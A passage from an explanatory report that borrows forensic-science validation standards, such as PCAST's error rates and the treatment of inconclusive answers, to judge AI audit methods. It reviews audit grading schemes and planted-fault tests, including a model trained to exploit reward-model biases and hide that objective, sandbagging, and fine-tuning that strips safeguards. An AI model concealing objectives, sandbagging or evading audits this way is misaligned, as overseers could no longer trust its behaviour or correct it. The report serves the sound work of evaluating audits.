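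That figure assumed that every mistake had been discovered. In real cases examiners seldom learn who left the print, so they can't tell a wrong match from a right one. FBI scientists later tested examiners on prints whose source the scientists knew, and found error rates of roughly one in several hundred. An AI auditor's record of no known misses is no better evidence than the fingerprint unit's record.

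### How the courts' reliance came to light

DNA analysis exposed errors in other forensic methods. In 1989 a New York court refused to admit DNA evidence because laboratories had no validated procedures for it, and scientists responded by developing reliable ones. By 2016, DNA tests had cleared 342 convicted people, many of whom had been convicted partly on faulty testimony about hairs, bullets or bite marks. In 2002, FBI researchers used DNA to check 80 old cases in which the bureau's examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable under the microscope. In 9 of them (11%), the hairs came from different people.

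*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (National Research Council, 2009), a study requested by Congress, concluded that DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with high certainty. For many methods, few published studies had tested whether they worked at all.

Courts already had a rule that could have exposed this. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if it is reliable, and listed a method's error rate among the factors they could consider. But the Court called the test flexible, and in reported criminal cases judges rarely excluded prosecution experts. In 2003, one appeals court declined to wait for more research on fingerprints because waiting would "make the best the enemy of the good".

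### Valid in principle and valid as applied

In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what else could be done to strengthen forensic science. PCAST responded with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), in which it considered two questions about each method separately.

A method is valid in principle, or has "foundational validity", if tests have shown that it gives consistent and correct results, with error rates low enough for its intended use. It is valid as applied if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand. That requires the examiner to have passed realistic tests, to let others see the laboratory notes, and to claim no more accuracy than the studies found.

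A valid method can still go wrong in use. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. Once the examiner had seen Mayfield's print, he or she reinterpreted five of the seven features first marked on the print from Madrid. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues later gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had matched in a real case years before, and said it was the mistaken Madrid pair. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The study was tiny, but it showed that information about a case can change an examiner's answer.

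The right way to test a method depends on how much judgement it involves. If a procedure is fully specified, like most DNA analysis, researchers can check each step separately. If it depends on an examiner's judgement, PCAST accepts only "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know. Most AI audit steps also depend on judgement. PCAST wants the samples to resemble real evidence and the examiners not to know the answers. It wants the researchers to fix their analysis in advance, have no stake in the result and make their data open, and it wants more than one group to find similar results.

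PCAST reports the upper limit of an error rate as well as the best estimate. If examiners make no errors in 100 tests, the true rate could still be 3%, since a 3% error rate would produce no errors about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). With no errors in ten tests, the true rate could be 26%.

### The verdicts

| Method | Wrong matches when the sources differed | PCAST's verdict in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
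| DNA from one or two people | Chance matches extremely rare; laboratory mistakes much likelier | Valid |
| DNA from three or more people, analysed by software | Depends on the mixture | Valid for three people if the smallest share is at least 20% |
| Fingerprints | 6 of 3,628 (1 in 604) and 42 of 995 (1 in 24) | Valid, with a substantial error rate |
| Firearms | 22 of 1,443 (1 in 66) | Not yet shown valid |
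| Bite marks | About 1 in 6 in two studies | Far from valid |

The counts for fingerprints and firearms leave out inconclusive answers. PCAST also found no suitable studies to support matching a shoeprint to one particular shoe.

The two **DNA** verdicts show how narrow a label can be. The laboratory work is much the same for simple and complex samples, but a mixture from several people is far harder to interpret. In a New York murder case, two competing programs gave conflicting results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA. The developer of one program told PCAST that the program didn't need testing, because its mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that the mathematics is sound but depends on assumptions about DNA profiles that need testing. A label for an AI audit method should likewise state which kinds of model and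 fault researchers tested the method on.

For **fingerprints**, the FBI study gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. To make the task realistic, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close matches from the wrong person. The Miami-Dade police study used easier pairs but found an error rate 25 times as high. Its researchers thought that 35 of the 42 errors were probably clerical, and without those the rate falls to 0.7%. PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results. That objection is right for a validation study, although a laboratory might catch some clerical errors in a real case.

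For **firearms**, prosecutors could cite dozens of studies with almost no errors, but in many of them the right answer was always present. Examiners received bullets or cartridge cases from a few guns, along with test shots from the same guns, so they could succeed by picking the closest match. Across four such studies, examiners made 2 wrong matches in more than 10,000 answers. The Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory instead gave 218 examiners separate comparisons in which the right gun might be missing, and they wrongly matched 1 in 66. Planted-fault tests could likewise make AI auditors look more accurate than they are, if the auditors know that a fault is always there.

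PCAST considered only the Ames study properly designed, so firearms analysis would be "partially supported" under the labels used here. **Bite-mark** analysis would get no label, because it appears to fail when tested. In one study, dentists certified in the method compared bite marks with three sets of teeth, none of which had made the marks, and still declared a match in 17% of cases. Examiners did not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

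### How to count "inconclusive"

Examiners may answer that they can't tell, and in the Ames study they did so in 735 of the 2,178 comparisons between different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 and wrongly declared one in 22. The error rate depends heavily on how the 735 inconclusive answers are counted.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
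| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST leaves inconclusive answers out when it calculates error rates, because a jury normally hears about a match and not about an inconclusive comparison. In its extreme example, a method tested 1,000 times gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 wrong matches. Calling this a 1% error rate would be absurd, since every definite answer was wrong. However, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), researchers almost always score inconclusive answers as correct.

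Leaving inconclusive answers out of the error rate doesn't fully solve the problem, because examiners can still avoid errors by declining the hard comparisons. Suppose two equally skilled examiners each get 80 easy pairs and 20 hard ones, and the two items in every pair came from different guns. One examiner answers everything and gets half the hard pairs wrong, for an error rate of 10%. The other answers "inconclusive" on all the hard pairs and scores 0%. If the second examiner is more willing to commit in a real case than in a test, the 0% will mislead the jury. But counting every inconclusive answer as an error would be unfair, since a damaged bullet may not carry enough information.

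Inconclusive answers can also hide misses. PCAST gives the sensitivity of the FBI fingerprint study as 92.5%. But *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) lists 1,856 inconclusive answers for same-finger pairs, or 31% of those in which the examiner had judged the crime-scene print good enough to identify someone. Examiners therefore correctly matched at most 69% of such pairs, so the 92.5% can't be a share of all of them.

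The simplest remedy is to publish all three counts, separately for same-source and different-source samples. AI auditors should do the same in planted-fault tests, and should not report "we could not tell" as a clean result.

### Objections and replies

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, accused PCAST of bias. The chair of PCAST's working group, Eric Lander, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the group included no forensic scientists. The complaint is fair because PCAST itself demanded researchers with no stake in the outcome, but it doesn't change the number of wrong matches in the studies.

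The prosecutors had a stronger argument that PCAST applied its rules inconsistently. PCAST accepted fingerprint analysis based on two studies that broke those rules. FBI scientists and their collaborators ran one, which PCAST acknowledged lacked independent oversight. A police department ran the other, which had not been published in a scientific journal. The only good firearms study had independent oversight, but PCAST rated firearms analysis lower because there was no second study. Under this report's definitions, fingerprint analysis narrowly misses the top label because people who use the method ran both studies.

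On the day the report came out, the Justice Department said PCAST had overlooked numerous suitable studies. PCAST asked for them, received responses from 26 parties and considered more than 400 papers. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no further studies.

A committee of fingerprint specialists feared that black-box studies would take money from research on how examiners reach their conclusions, which could lead to more objective methods. PCAST agreed that this research should come first for methods with known error rates, but not for untested methods that examiners already use in court.

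In January 2021 the Justice Department argued that examiners compare patterns by eye and do not measure anything, so the rules of measurement science do not apply to them. It also argued that science has no single way to validate a method, and that no single error rate fits every laboratory, examiner and case. Dror replied, in Temple Law School's *“Trumpian” Forensics* (2021), that "attacking use of error rates is attacking scientific measurement".

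The department's first objection is weak. Whether or not an examiner measures anything, the statement that a bullet came from a certain gun is true or false, and researchers can count how often such statements are false. The second objection is stronger, because laboratories do validate methods in several ways, as the standard ISO/IEC 17025 allows. But none of the organisations that wrote to PCAST named another way to establish the accuracy of a method that depends on judgement.

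The third objection is correct. In the Ames study, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 wrong matches, so the average error rate describes hardly any individual examiner. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* also criticises researchers who treat the result of one well-designed study as the error rate of a whole discipline. But these are reasons to test each examiner as well as the method, as PCAST's second kind of validity requires, and to test individual audit teams.

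### What changed in practice

The Justice Department noted in its 2021 statement that several courts have cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners may say about the source of a bullet. Some laboratories have also begun to test their staff without warning. By 2016, the Houston Forensic Science Center was slipping test samples into the ordinary work of its firearms examiners, which is a harder check than the usual announced test. The president of the leading American testing firm had said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

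PCAST wanted an agency with no stake in the results to evaluate forensic methods every year, and proposed NIST. NIST's *Scientific Foundation Reviews* describes a programme that documents the evidence for a method's reliability and the gaps in that evidence. Its reviews cover digital evidence and DNA mixtures, among other subjects. Progress has been slow. In late November 2026, ten years after PCAST's report, NIST's web page for *Firearm Examination* still listed the draft review as forthcoming.

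NIST and the research organisation Noblis have run a new black-box study of bullet comparisons. A working group's report, *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (NIST, 2025), recommends changes to casework, training and testimony. PCAST's 2016 count of one suitable firearms study therefore needs to be revisited. A label on an audit step should carry a date for the same reason.

Forensic science also has a public registry of approved standards, run by the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which NIST administers. In June, OSAC added a guide to finding and preserving trace evidence (OSAC, 2026). The registry's existing firearms standards include one on handling weapons safely and one on examining and testing them, and in late 2025 a standards body published new education and training requirements for firearms examiners. These documents may well improve the work, but PCAST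 warned that protocols, training and certification cannot replace a measured error rate. A laboratory could follow all of them without knowing how often its examiners match a bullet to the wrong gun.

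## Proposals to grade AI audits and safety research

AI researchers have started to propose their own grading schemes. One scheme from 2026 grades how deep an audit goes, another grades the published record behind a safety claim, and a third grades the output of software that checks whether a test is valid. PCAST demanded a measured error rate for forensic methods, but none of these schemes requires one for the audit method itself.

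### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the paper appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as an unusually action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits. AVERI doesn't intend to become the main auditor.

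An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures how confident auditors are in their conclusions about a company. An audit can have a high AAL even if it finds that the company's safeguards are very poor. The auditors state the level in their own report. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an oversight body, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, to inspect auditors' work.

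| Level | Access | Scope | Reliance on company statements | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Prompts and outputs, a few internal documents | One system, usually for a few weeks | Heavy | Misses any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the models' internals, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | One or more systems and company practices, for months | Auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather | Catches carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
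| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, any process or decision | All company activities, for several years | Auditors check every important claim directly | Catches most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware and short-notice inspections | The whole company, continuously | Auditors assume that the company may cheat | Catches even small hidden training runs, but perhaps not a completely new trick |

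The higher levels are meant to rule out more of the abstraction errors described earlier. For example, auditors who examine only a company's flagship product may miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. Even if the public product is well defended, thieves may be able to copy the model from a poorly defended research server.

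Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Each level also has a sample conclusion. At AAL-1, the auditors found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, computing records show no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the company has kept to agreed limits on further training, even allowing for attempts to cheat. The scale mostly grades whether the company is telling the truth. Only the AAL-1 conclusion is about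 what a model can do, and the others are increasingly about the company's honesty.

### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Auditors first need to know that they have seen everything. An employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model out on a USB stick, and neither act leaves much trace. One remedy is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company's chips could supply with the power its declared projects used. A large gap could mean a secret training run. Compute accounting is technically hard, and methods for proving how a company used its chips during training still need research. Rewards for whistleblowers would also help and would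 be simpler.

Auditors need the information that a company most needs to protect. Software can let outsiders test a model without seeing its internals, while the company hosts the test without seeing the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Finally, a company can change its systems the day after an inspection. To detect this, auditors could work permanently inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants, or install devices that report changes automatically. Brundage and colleagues think that permanent on-site auditors could support early AAL-3 trials, although it would be hard to vet the people involved as intensively across the whole industry.

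### How a deep audit can use untested methods

At AAL-2, auditors look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. At AAL-3, they add comprehensive research on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues don't say how often either kind of search succeeds. An audit could therefore meet all of AAL-3's conditions on access, duration and independence and still rely on an untested search.

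The lists of what each level cannot detect have the same gap. The list for AAL-1 includes abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would bring out, but the lists for AAL-2 and above omit them, as if more access and time were sure to reveal them. Brundage and colleagues mention unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty at AAL-3, but still say that an AAL-3 conclusion is highly likely to be true.

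Depth and method contribute separately to an audit's sensitivity. Let c be the chance that the auditors examine the faulty system in the form the company uses, and let s be the chance that their method then finds the fault. The audit's sensitivity is c × s. In an invented example, a shallow audit with c = 0.5 and s = 0.6 finds 30% of faults. Raising c to 0.9 increases this to 54%. A deep audit with c = 0.9 but a poor method with s = 0.1 finds only 9%. Deeper access may also raise s, since some methods require access to a model's internals, but researchers have to measure this effect for each method.

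Brundage and colleagues write that audits give meaningful assurance only if the underlying evaluations are sound. They ask for construct validity, realistic test conditions, thorough elicitation and strong attacks on safeguards. They also ask auditors to set their questions and criteria in advance and document their work so that another team can repeat it.

These demands describe a good method, but no level requires auditors to show that their method meets them. Repeating the work won't reveal the problem if the second team uses the same insensitive search. Another of their proposals, measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, has the same limitation.

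Their research agenda comes closer to a solution. It includes independent teams that try to fake monitoring records, bypass the monitoring or build secret systems. These would be planted-fault tests of the tools for catching a dishonest company. If auditors ran similar tests of their methods for finding dangerous abilities and hidden objectives, and had to report the results to claim AAL-3, readers could learn much more from the level about how far to trust a clean result.

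Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches. Nobody has tested whether higher levels produce more accurate conclusions, though the claim sounds reasonable.

### A code for safety research

Much of the evidence about audit methods comes from research papers, so anyone grading a method must decide how far to trust them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code called ECAISA (Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment). Journals, conferences, funders and laboratories would use it to grade the record behind a research claim, meaning the paper, its appendices and any data or software its authors link to. A good score would certify that outsiders can check and challenge the claim, not that an AI system is safe.

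A paper gets 0 on a principle if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if the paper meets the requirement. When in doubt, the grader gives the lower score.

| Principle | Main requirements for a score of 2 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Release enough material for others to scrutinise the work, or explain what is withheld and who can see it |
| Full reporting | Report failures, name funders and conflicts of interest, keep a public channel for corrections |
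| Proportionate claims | Use clear measures and baselines, and check that the result is robust |
| Independent verification | Have an outside team repeat the work or try to break the result |
| Care of materials | Keep permanent, numbered versions with a named maintainer |
| Red-teaming | Attack the system methodically and report which attacks worked |
| Uncertainty | List assumptions and unknowns, and state the remaining risk |
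| Decision relevance | State what the result does and doesn't imply, and when people may rely on it |

The requirements depend on how people will use the claim. Researchers doing exploratory work only need to label their conjectures, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify releasing a model has to follow all eight principles. A lottery would choose some of the important claims for independent checking, to discourage empty compliance and so that authors couldn't pick only their strongest results.

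Two inconsistencies in the rubric need fixing. A paper can earn a 2 for independent verification by releasing a package that helps outsiders test the result. The rubric's summary also requires evidence that outsiders have used the package, but the detailed instructions accept a clearly defined protocol instead, so a paper could get full marks for verification before anyone has verified it. The eighth principle is first presented as "epistemic hygiene", which covers habits such as separating speculation from fact, but the rubric scores decision relevance instead.

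### What the ECAISA trials found

Navaie tried the rubric on eight influential papers: four on training models from human preferences, two on red-teaming and safety evaluation, and one each on interpretability and robustness to attack. All eight scored 0 for full reporting and 0 for uncertainty. A second person scored three of the papers, and the two scorers agreed on 20 of 24 scores (83%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79. This version of kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 as four times as serious as one between neighbouring scores.

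This is encouraging for a first attempt, but it covers only three papers, and the kappa may overstate the rubric's reliability. Every paper scored 0 on two principles, and every group of papers averaged exactly 1 on two others (proportionate claims and decision relevance). Someone who knew this pattern could fill in about half the form without reading the papers. That kind of agreement raises a kappa calculated over all 24 scores, so the kappa doesn't show that graders can tell a better paper from a worse one on any single principle.

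The text also wrongly describes independent verification as near zero in every group, when the averages it reports are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. A score of 1 requires only strong checks by the original team, so the papers may still have lacked outside verification.

In a separate pilot, Navaie looked for five simpler markers in ten papers. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One met the disclosure marker, and one met the complete-reporting marker. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim.

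The 95% interval for that last figure is 0 to 27.8%. When none of n papers has a feature, the upper limit of this kind of interval is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), and here n is 10. Independent verification is therefore unlikely to be the norm, but the result is compatible with a rate of one paper in four. The planned full study covers at least 30 papers, and if none of them has the feature either, the upper limit will fall to about 11%.

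The interval accounts for chance in the selection of papers but not for mistakes in reading them. Navaie coded all ten alone and had a stake in the outcome, since this finding is the most direct argument for the code's verification rule. The marker also covers only verification that the paper itself cites, but other teams usually repeat an experiment after it is published. So the pilot is better evidence that safety papers are published without outside checks than that nobody checks them later.

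Navaie acknowledges most of these limits and calls ECAISA a proposal, not a validated intervention. The testing plan starts by having more graders score more papers. Later stages would check whether high-scoring papers hold up better than low-scoring ones, then compare research produced with and without the code. Until someone runs those later stages, the claim that the code makes safety research more reliable is untested.

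A tested version of the rubric could be used for audit steps as ratings of bias are used in GRADE, to help people decide how much weight to give a study of an audit method. It could not replace the study's result, because a paper might score 2 on every principle while reporting that the method misses most faults.

### Five hidden failures in checks of benchmarks

A carefully documented result can still be wrong because of an unnoticed software error. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found several such errors in their own work. They had built software that edits the questions in safety benchmarks to check the benchmarks' construct validity. Some edits change only the format or wording, and a good test should give nearly the same score afterwards. Others change what the test is about, for example by replacing a safe request with a dangerous one, and the score should usually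 change.

They summarised the result as a ratio:

effect of changing the subject / max(effect of changing the format, effect of rewording, 0.01)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. XSTest, for example, measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. For the small model Qwen-2.5-7B, swapping safe and unsafe requests changed the score by 0.817 on average, while reformatting and rewording them each changed it by 0.14. The ratio is 0.817/0.14, or about 5.8, so the score depended far more on whether the requests were safe than on how they were phrased.

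Li and colleagues applied the software to five benchmarks and two small open models, with 200 questions per benchmark. They ran into five kinds of failure that a reader of the final numbers could not have seen:

1. An edit never reached the model. One edit changed the labels on the answer options. The researchers had updated one file to apply it, but the scoring program built its questions in another file, so the edit had no effect at all on two benchmarks. A check of the first file alone suggested that fewer than 2% of edits were failing.
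2. The software could not read the answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it recognised only 44% of Qwen's answers and counted the rest as wrong. An edit that changed the style of the answers could then change the score without changing what the model believed.
3. The scoring did not follow the benchmark's rules. The model Mistral-7B appeared to score 99% for fairness on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping. The software had marked the more stereotyped sentence in each pair as correct, so the model had actually preferred the stereotype almost every time.
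4. The error margins were calculated incorrectly. To estimate uncertainty, the software repeatedly drew random samples of questions. It drew the original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belonged with its original. This made the margins unreliable.
5. The ratio did not suit the benchmark. BBQ tests whether a model's answers depend on a person's social group, so a fair model should not change its answer when the group changes. The ratio treats that stability as a failure.

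The third kind occurred again while the researchers were repairing the first. Their new scorer for ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, checked only the 50 most likely next words. The two words it needed were usually not among them, so it used a default answer. The measured effects of format and wording were therefore exactly zero, which made the benchmark look excellent. The researchers noticed the problem only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

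The evidence for the fourth failure is the weakest. The example comes from a third model that the researchers had dropped from the study, and they had no direct comparison of the same results before and after the repair.

### The six-check gate

To keep such results out of audit reports, Li and colleagues propose six checks:

| Check | What it requires | State in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edits reach the scorer | Fewer than 20% of edits have no effect on the scored text, and any software that extracts answers can read at least 95% | Partly working |
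| 2. Better than guessing | The original score is clearly above a trivial strategy such as guessing | Working |
| 3. Meaningful ratio | Format or wording changes the score by at least 0.02 | Working |
| 4. Paired uncertainty | Each edited question stays with its original when the software estimates error | Working |
| 5. Type of benchmark | The report says whether the score should change or stay the same | Proposed |
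| 6. Safe repairs | Every repair comes with a test for the old error and an inspection of the new output | Proposed |

Each pair of a model and a benchmark then gets the first status on this list that applies:

1. Ineligible, because the software cannot confirm that the edits reach the scored text.
2. Failed, because the pair did not pass check 2, 3 or 4.
3. Scorer unvalidated, because nobody has compared the automatic scoring with human judgements or another reference.
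4. Ineligible, because the ratio does not suit the benchmark.
5. Exploratory, because the pair passed everything so far but check 5 or 6 is not yet in place.
6. Confirmatory, because all six checks are in place and the pair passed them.

The ten pairs came out as follows:

| Benchmark | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | Ineligible (edits) | Ineligible (edits) |
| BBQ | Failed | Ineligible (ratio) |
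| XSTest | Scorer unvalidated | Failed |
| ToxiGen | Scorer unvalidated | Scorer unvalidated |
| TruthfulQA | Exploratory | Exploratory |

Mistral's result on XSTest shows why a gate is useful. Its ratio of about 85 was so high mainly because the denominator was tiny, as changes of format and wording had moved the score by at most 0.012. The model's original score of 0.565 was also too close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

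No pair could have become confirmatory, because the rules require all six checks to be in place and two existed only as proposals. Both TruthfulQA pairs passed every implemented check, so the lack of confirmatory pairs reflects unfinished work on the gate and isn't evidence against the benchmarks. Li and colleagues say this clearly, and they also warn that even a confirmatory result would show only that the score moved a lot, not that it moved in the right direction.

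The other counts depend partly on the order of the list. Qwen on BBQ failed check 2, but the ratio was also unsuitable for that benchmark. Mistral on XSTest failed checks 2 and 3, and its scorer was also unvalidated. If the list put the problems with scorers and ratios ahead of the numerical failures, there would be four ineligible pairs, four with unvalidated scorers and none counted as failed. Li and colleagues put the numerical failures first because the reader learns something specific about the pair from them. An audit report would do better to list every problem than to rely on a single status.

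No one has measured how often the gate catches failures. The researchers designed it around failures they had already found, then applied it to the same software. They considered planting faults in a working program but preferred to record failures that occurred naturally, because planting requires knowing in advance which faults to plant. That was a sensible way to discover failures, but it can't show what share of them the gate catches. To measure that, someone else could plant a mixture of known and unfamiliar errors in several teams' software and count how many the gate misses. Until then, the gate is a heuristic based on real errors.

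Li and colleagues also recommend that auditors publish a log of the errors they found in their own software, which they could start doing immediately. Each entry would describe how the error appeared in the results, whether it came from the original program or a later repair, and how much correcting it changed the main figure. Without such a log, readers can't tell a carefully checked program from one that has never been inspected.

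### Audit cards

An audit card records the circumstances of an audit in a standard form. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Audit Cards*, drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The card has entries for who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

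Staufer and colleagues used these nine items to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, many written by the developers themselves. Each item received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for full information. The overall average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on describing limitations, averaging 1.30, and next highest on describing what they evaluated, averaging 1.25. Only seven of the 20 gave any information about access and resources, and only three gave any about how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

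These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report gets the full 2 points for review if it states that nobody reviewed it and explains why. That is reasonable for a card meant to give readers the facts they need to judge an audit. Without the entry on access, for example, readers would struggle to work out which AAL an audit had reached. But auditors could fill in every entry perfectly and still have used a method that misses most faults.

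A grade of the method would still fit on the card under "how", where auditors already have to explain why their procedure suits the purpose of the evaluation. They could add the label for each step, its date, and the sensitivity and false positive rate from the best available test. If no such test exists, they should say so.

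## Searching a model for hidden objectives

Researchers have run several planted-fault tests of one audit step, the search for hidden objectives. A model with a hidden objective might, for example, favour one country's interests when it discusses foreign policy and deny it when asked. Auditors also look for undisclosed habits, such as inventing sources or faking solutions to programming problems that have no solution. These tendencies can arise by accident in training, or someone can train them in on purpose.

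Auditors can question the model, read its training data, or examine its internals, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Any customer can question the model, but for most commercial models the other two techniques require the developer's cooperation.

### The auditing game of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers called this an auditing game. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had been trained.

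The planted objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. Because of these biases, a model can earn a high score with an answer that people wouldn't prefer. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model first learned from invented documents about some 50 supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. The researchers then trained it to act on all but five of these biases, and finally trained it not to reveal the objective.

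The five remaining biases helped show whether a model had learned a general aim or only a list of habits. When Sheshadri and Gupta's team repeated the procedure on another model, it also exploited these five biases without being trained to.

Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. These three could access the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Between them, the successful teams used unusual prompts, searched the training data and analyzed the internals.

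The result is only weak evidence that deeper access helps. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, such as less skill, there would be a one in four chance that the failing team was the one with the least access.

### How little four teams can prove

Three successes in four give the wide 95% interval mentioned earlier, from about 19% to 99%. To find the lower end, take the success rate p at which three or more successes in four would happen only 2.5% of the time:

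4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.19

The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.99

So the game's result is consistent with auditors missing anywhere from four in five such objectives to almost none. Testing more teams would narrow the interval, but only for this objective in this model. To learn how often auditors find hidden objectives in general, researchers also have to vary the objective.

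The game also could not measure false positives, because every team examined a model with a fault, as in the firearms tests where the right gun was always present.

### Replacing the teams with software

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* introduced AI agents that can play the same game repeatedly, starting fresh each time. One agent investigated the model from the original game, using tools to question it, search its training data and examine its internals. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

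That is less than one might expect from many attempts. If the copies' errors were independent and the combining agent always recognised a correct answer, four copies would be enough to reach 43% (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the copies tended to make the same mistakes or the combining agent discarded some correct answers.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named in advance. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours (95% interval 35% to 93%), though a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. Anthropic used the original game to develop the first agent, so the 13% and 42% figures may not hold for unfamiliar models.

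*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them right.

Concealment can make hidden objectives harder to detect. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

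These rates overstate how well an agent would do in an auditor's report, because a successful run may include nine false accusations among its ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted fault, so *AuditBench* doesn't provide a false positive rate. The 896 runs for each set of tools covered only 14 behaviours, and the number of behaviours matters more than the number of runs for judging how an agent would do on a new behaviour.

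### Questioning the model

An agent that used only ordinary conversation found the planted behaviour in about a third of *AuditBench* runs. The table shows the results when the agent could also prompt the model in other ways.

| Added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of Petri, an automated tool that tests models in conversation | 30.9% |
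| Unusual prompt formats that the agent had to use by itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same formats, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

The unusual formats were of little use on their own, partly because the agent never tried them in two-thirds of the runs that offered one. Petri's records distracted the agent, which spent its time on the suspicions they raised and put fewer of its own questions to the model. These figures therefore reflect both the tool and the agent using it, and a more capable agent or a human expert might do better with the same tools.

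Results can also change when researchers plant the same objective in a different model. In the original game, two unusual ways of prompting produced revealing answers 1.2% and 11.4% of the time. Even the lower rate can be useful, because an auditor who collects 100 answers has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried both techniques on their own model with the same planted objective, the rates fell to nearly zero.

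Questioning did worse in one of the few studies that measured false positives. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) examined a service that lets customers adapt a commercial model by training it on their own data, which a malicious customer can use to remove the model's safeguards. The researchers prepared eight harmful adaptations and five benign ones. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each one 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers could then set the score that counted as an alarm and see how many harmful adaptations the agent caught at a given false positive rate.

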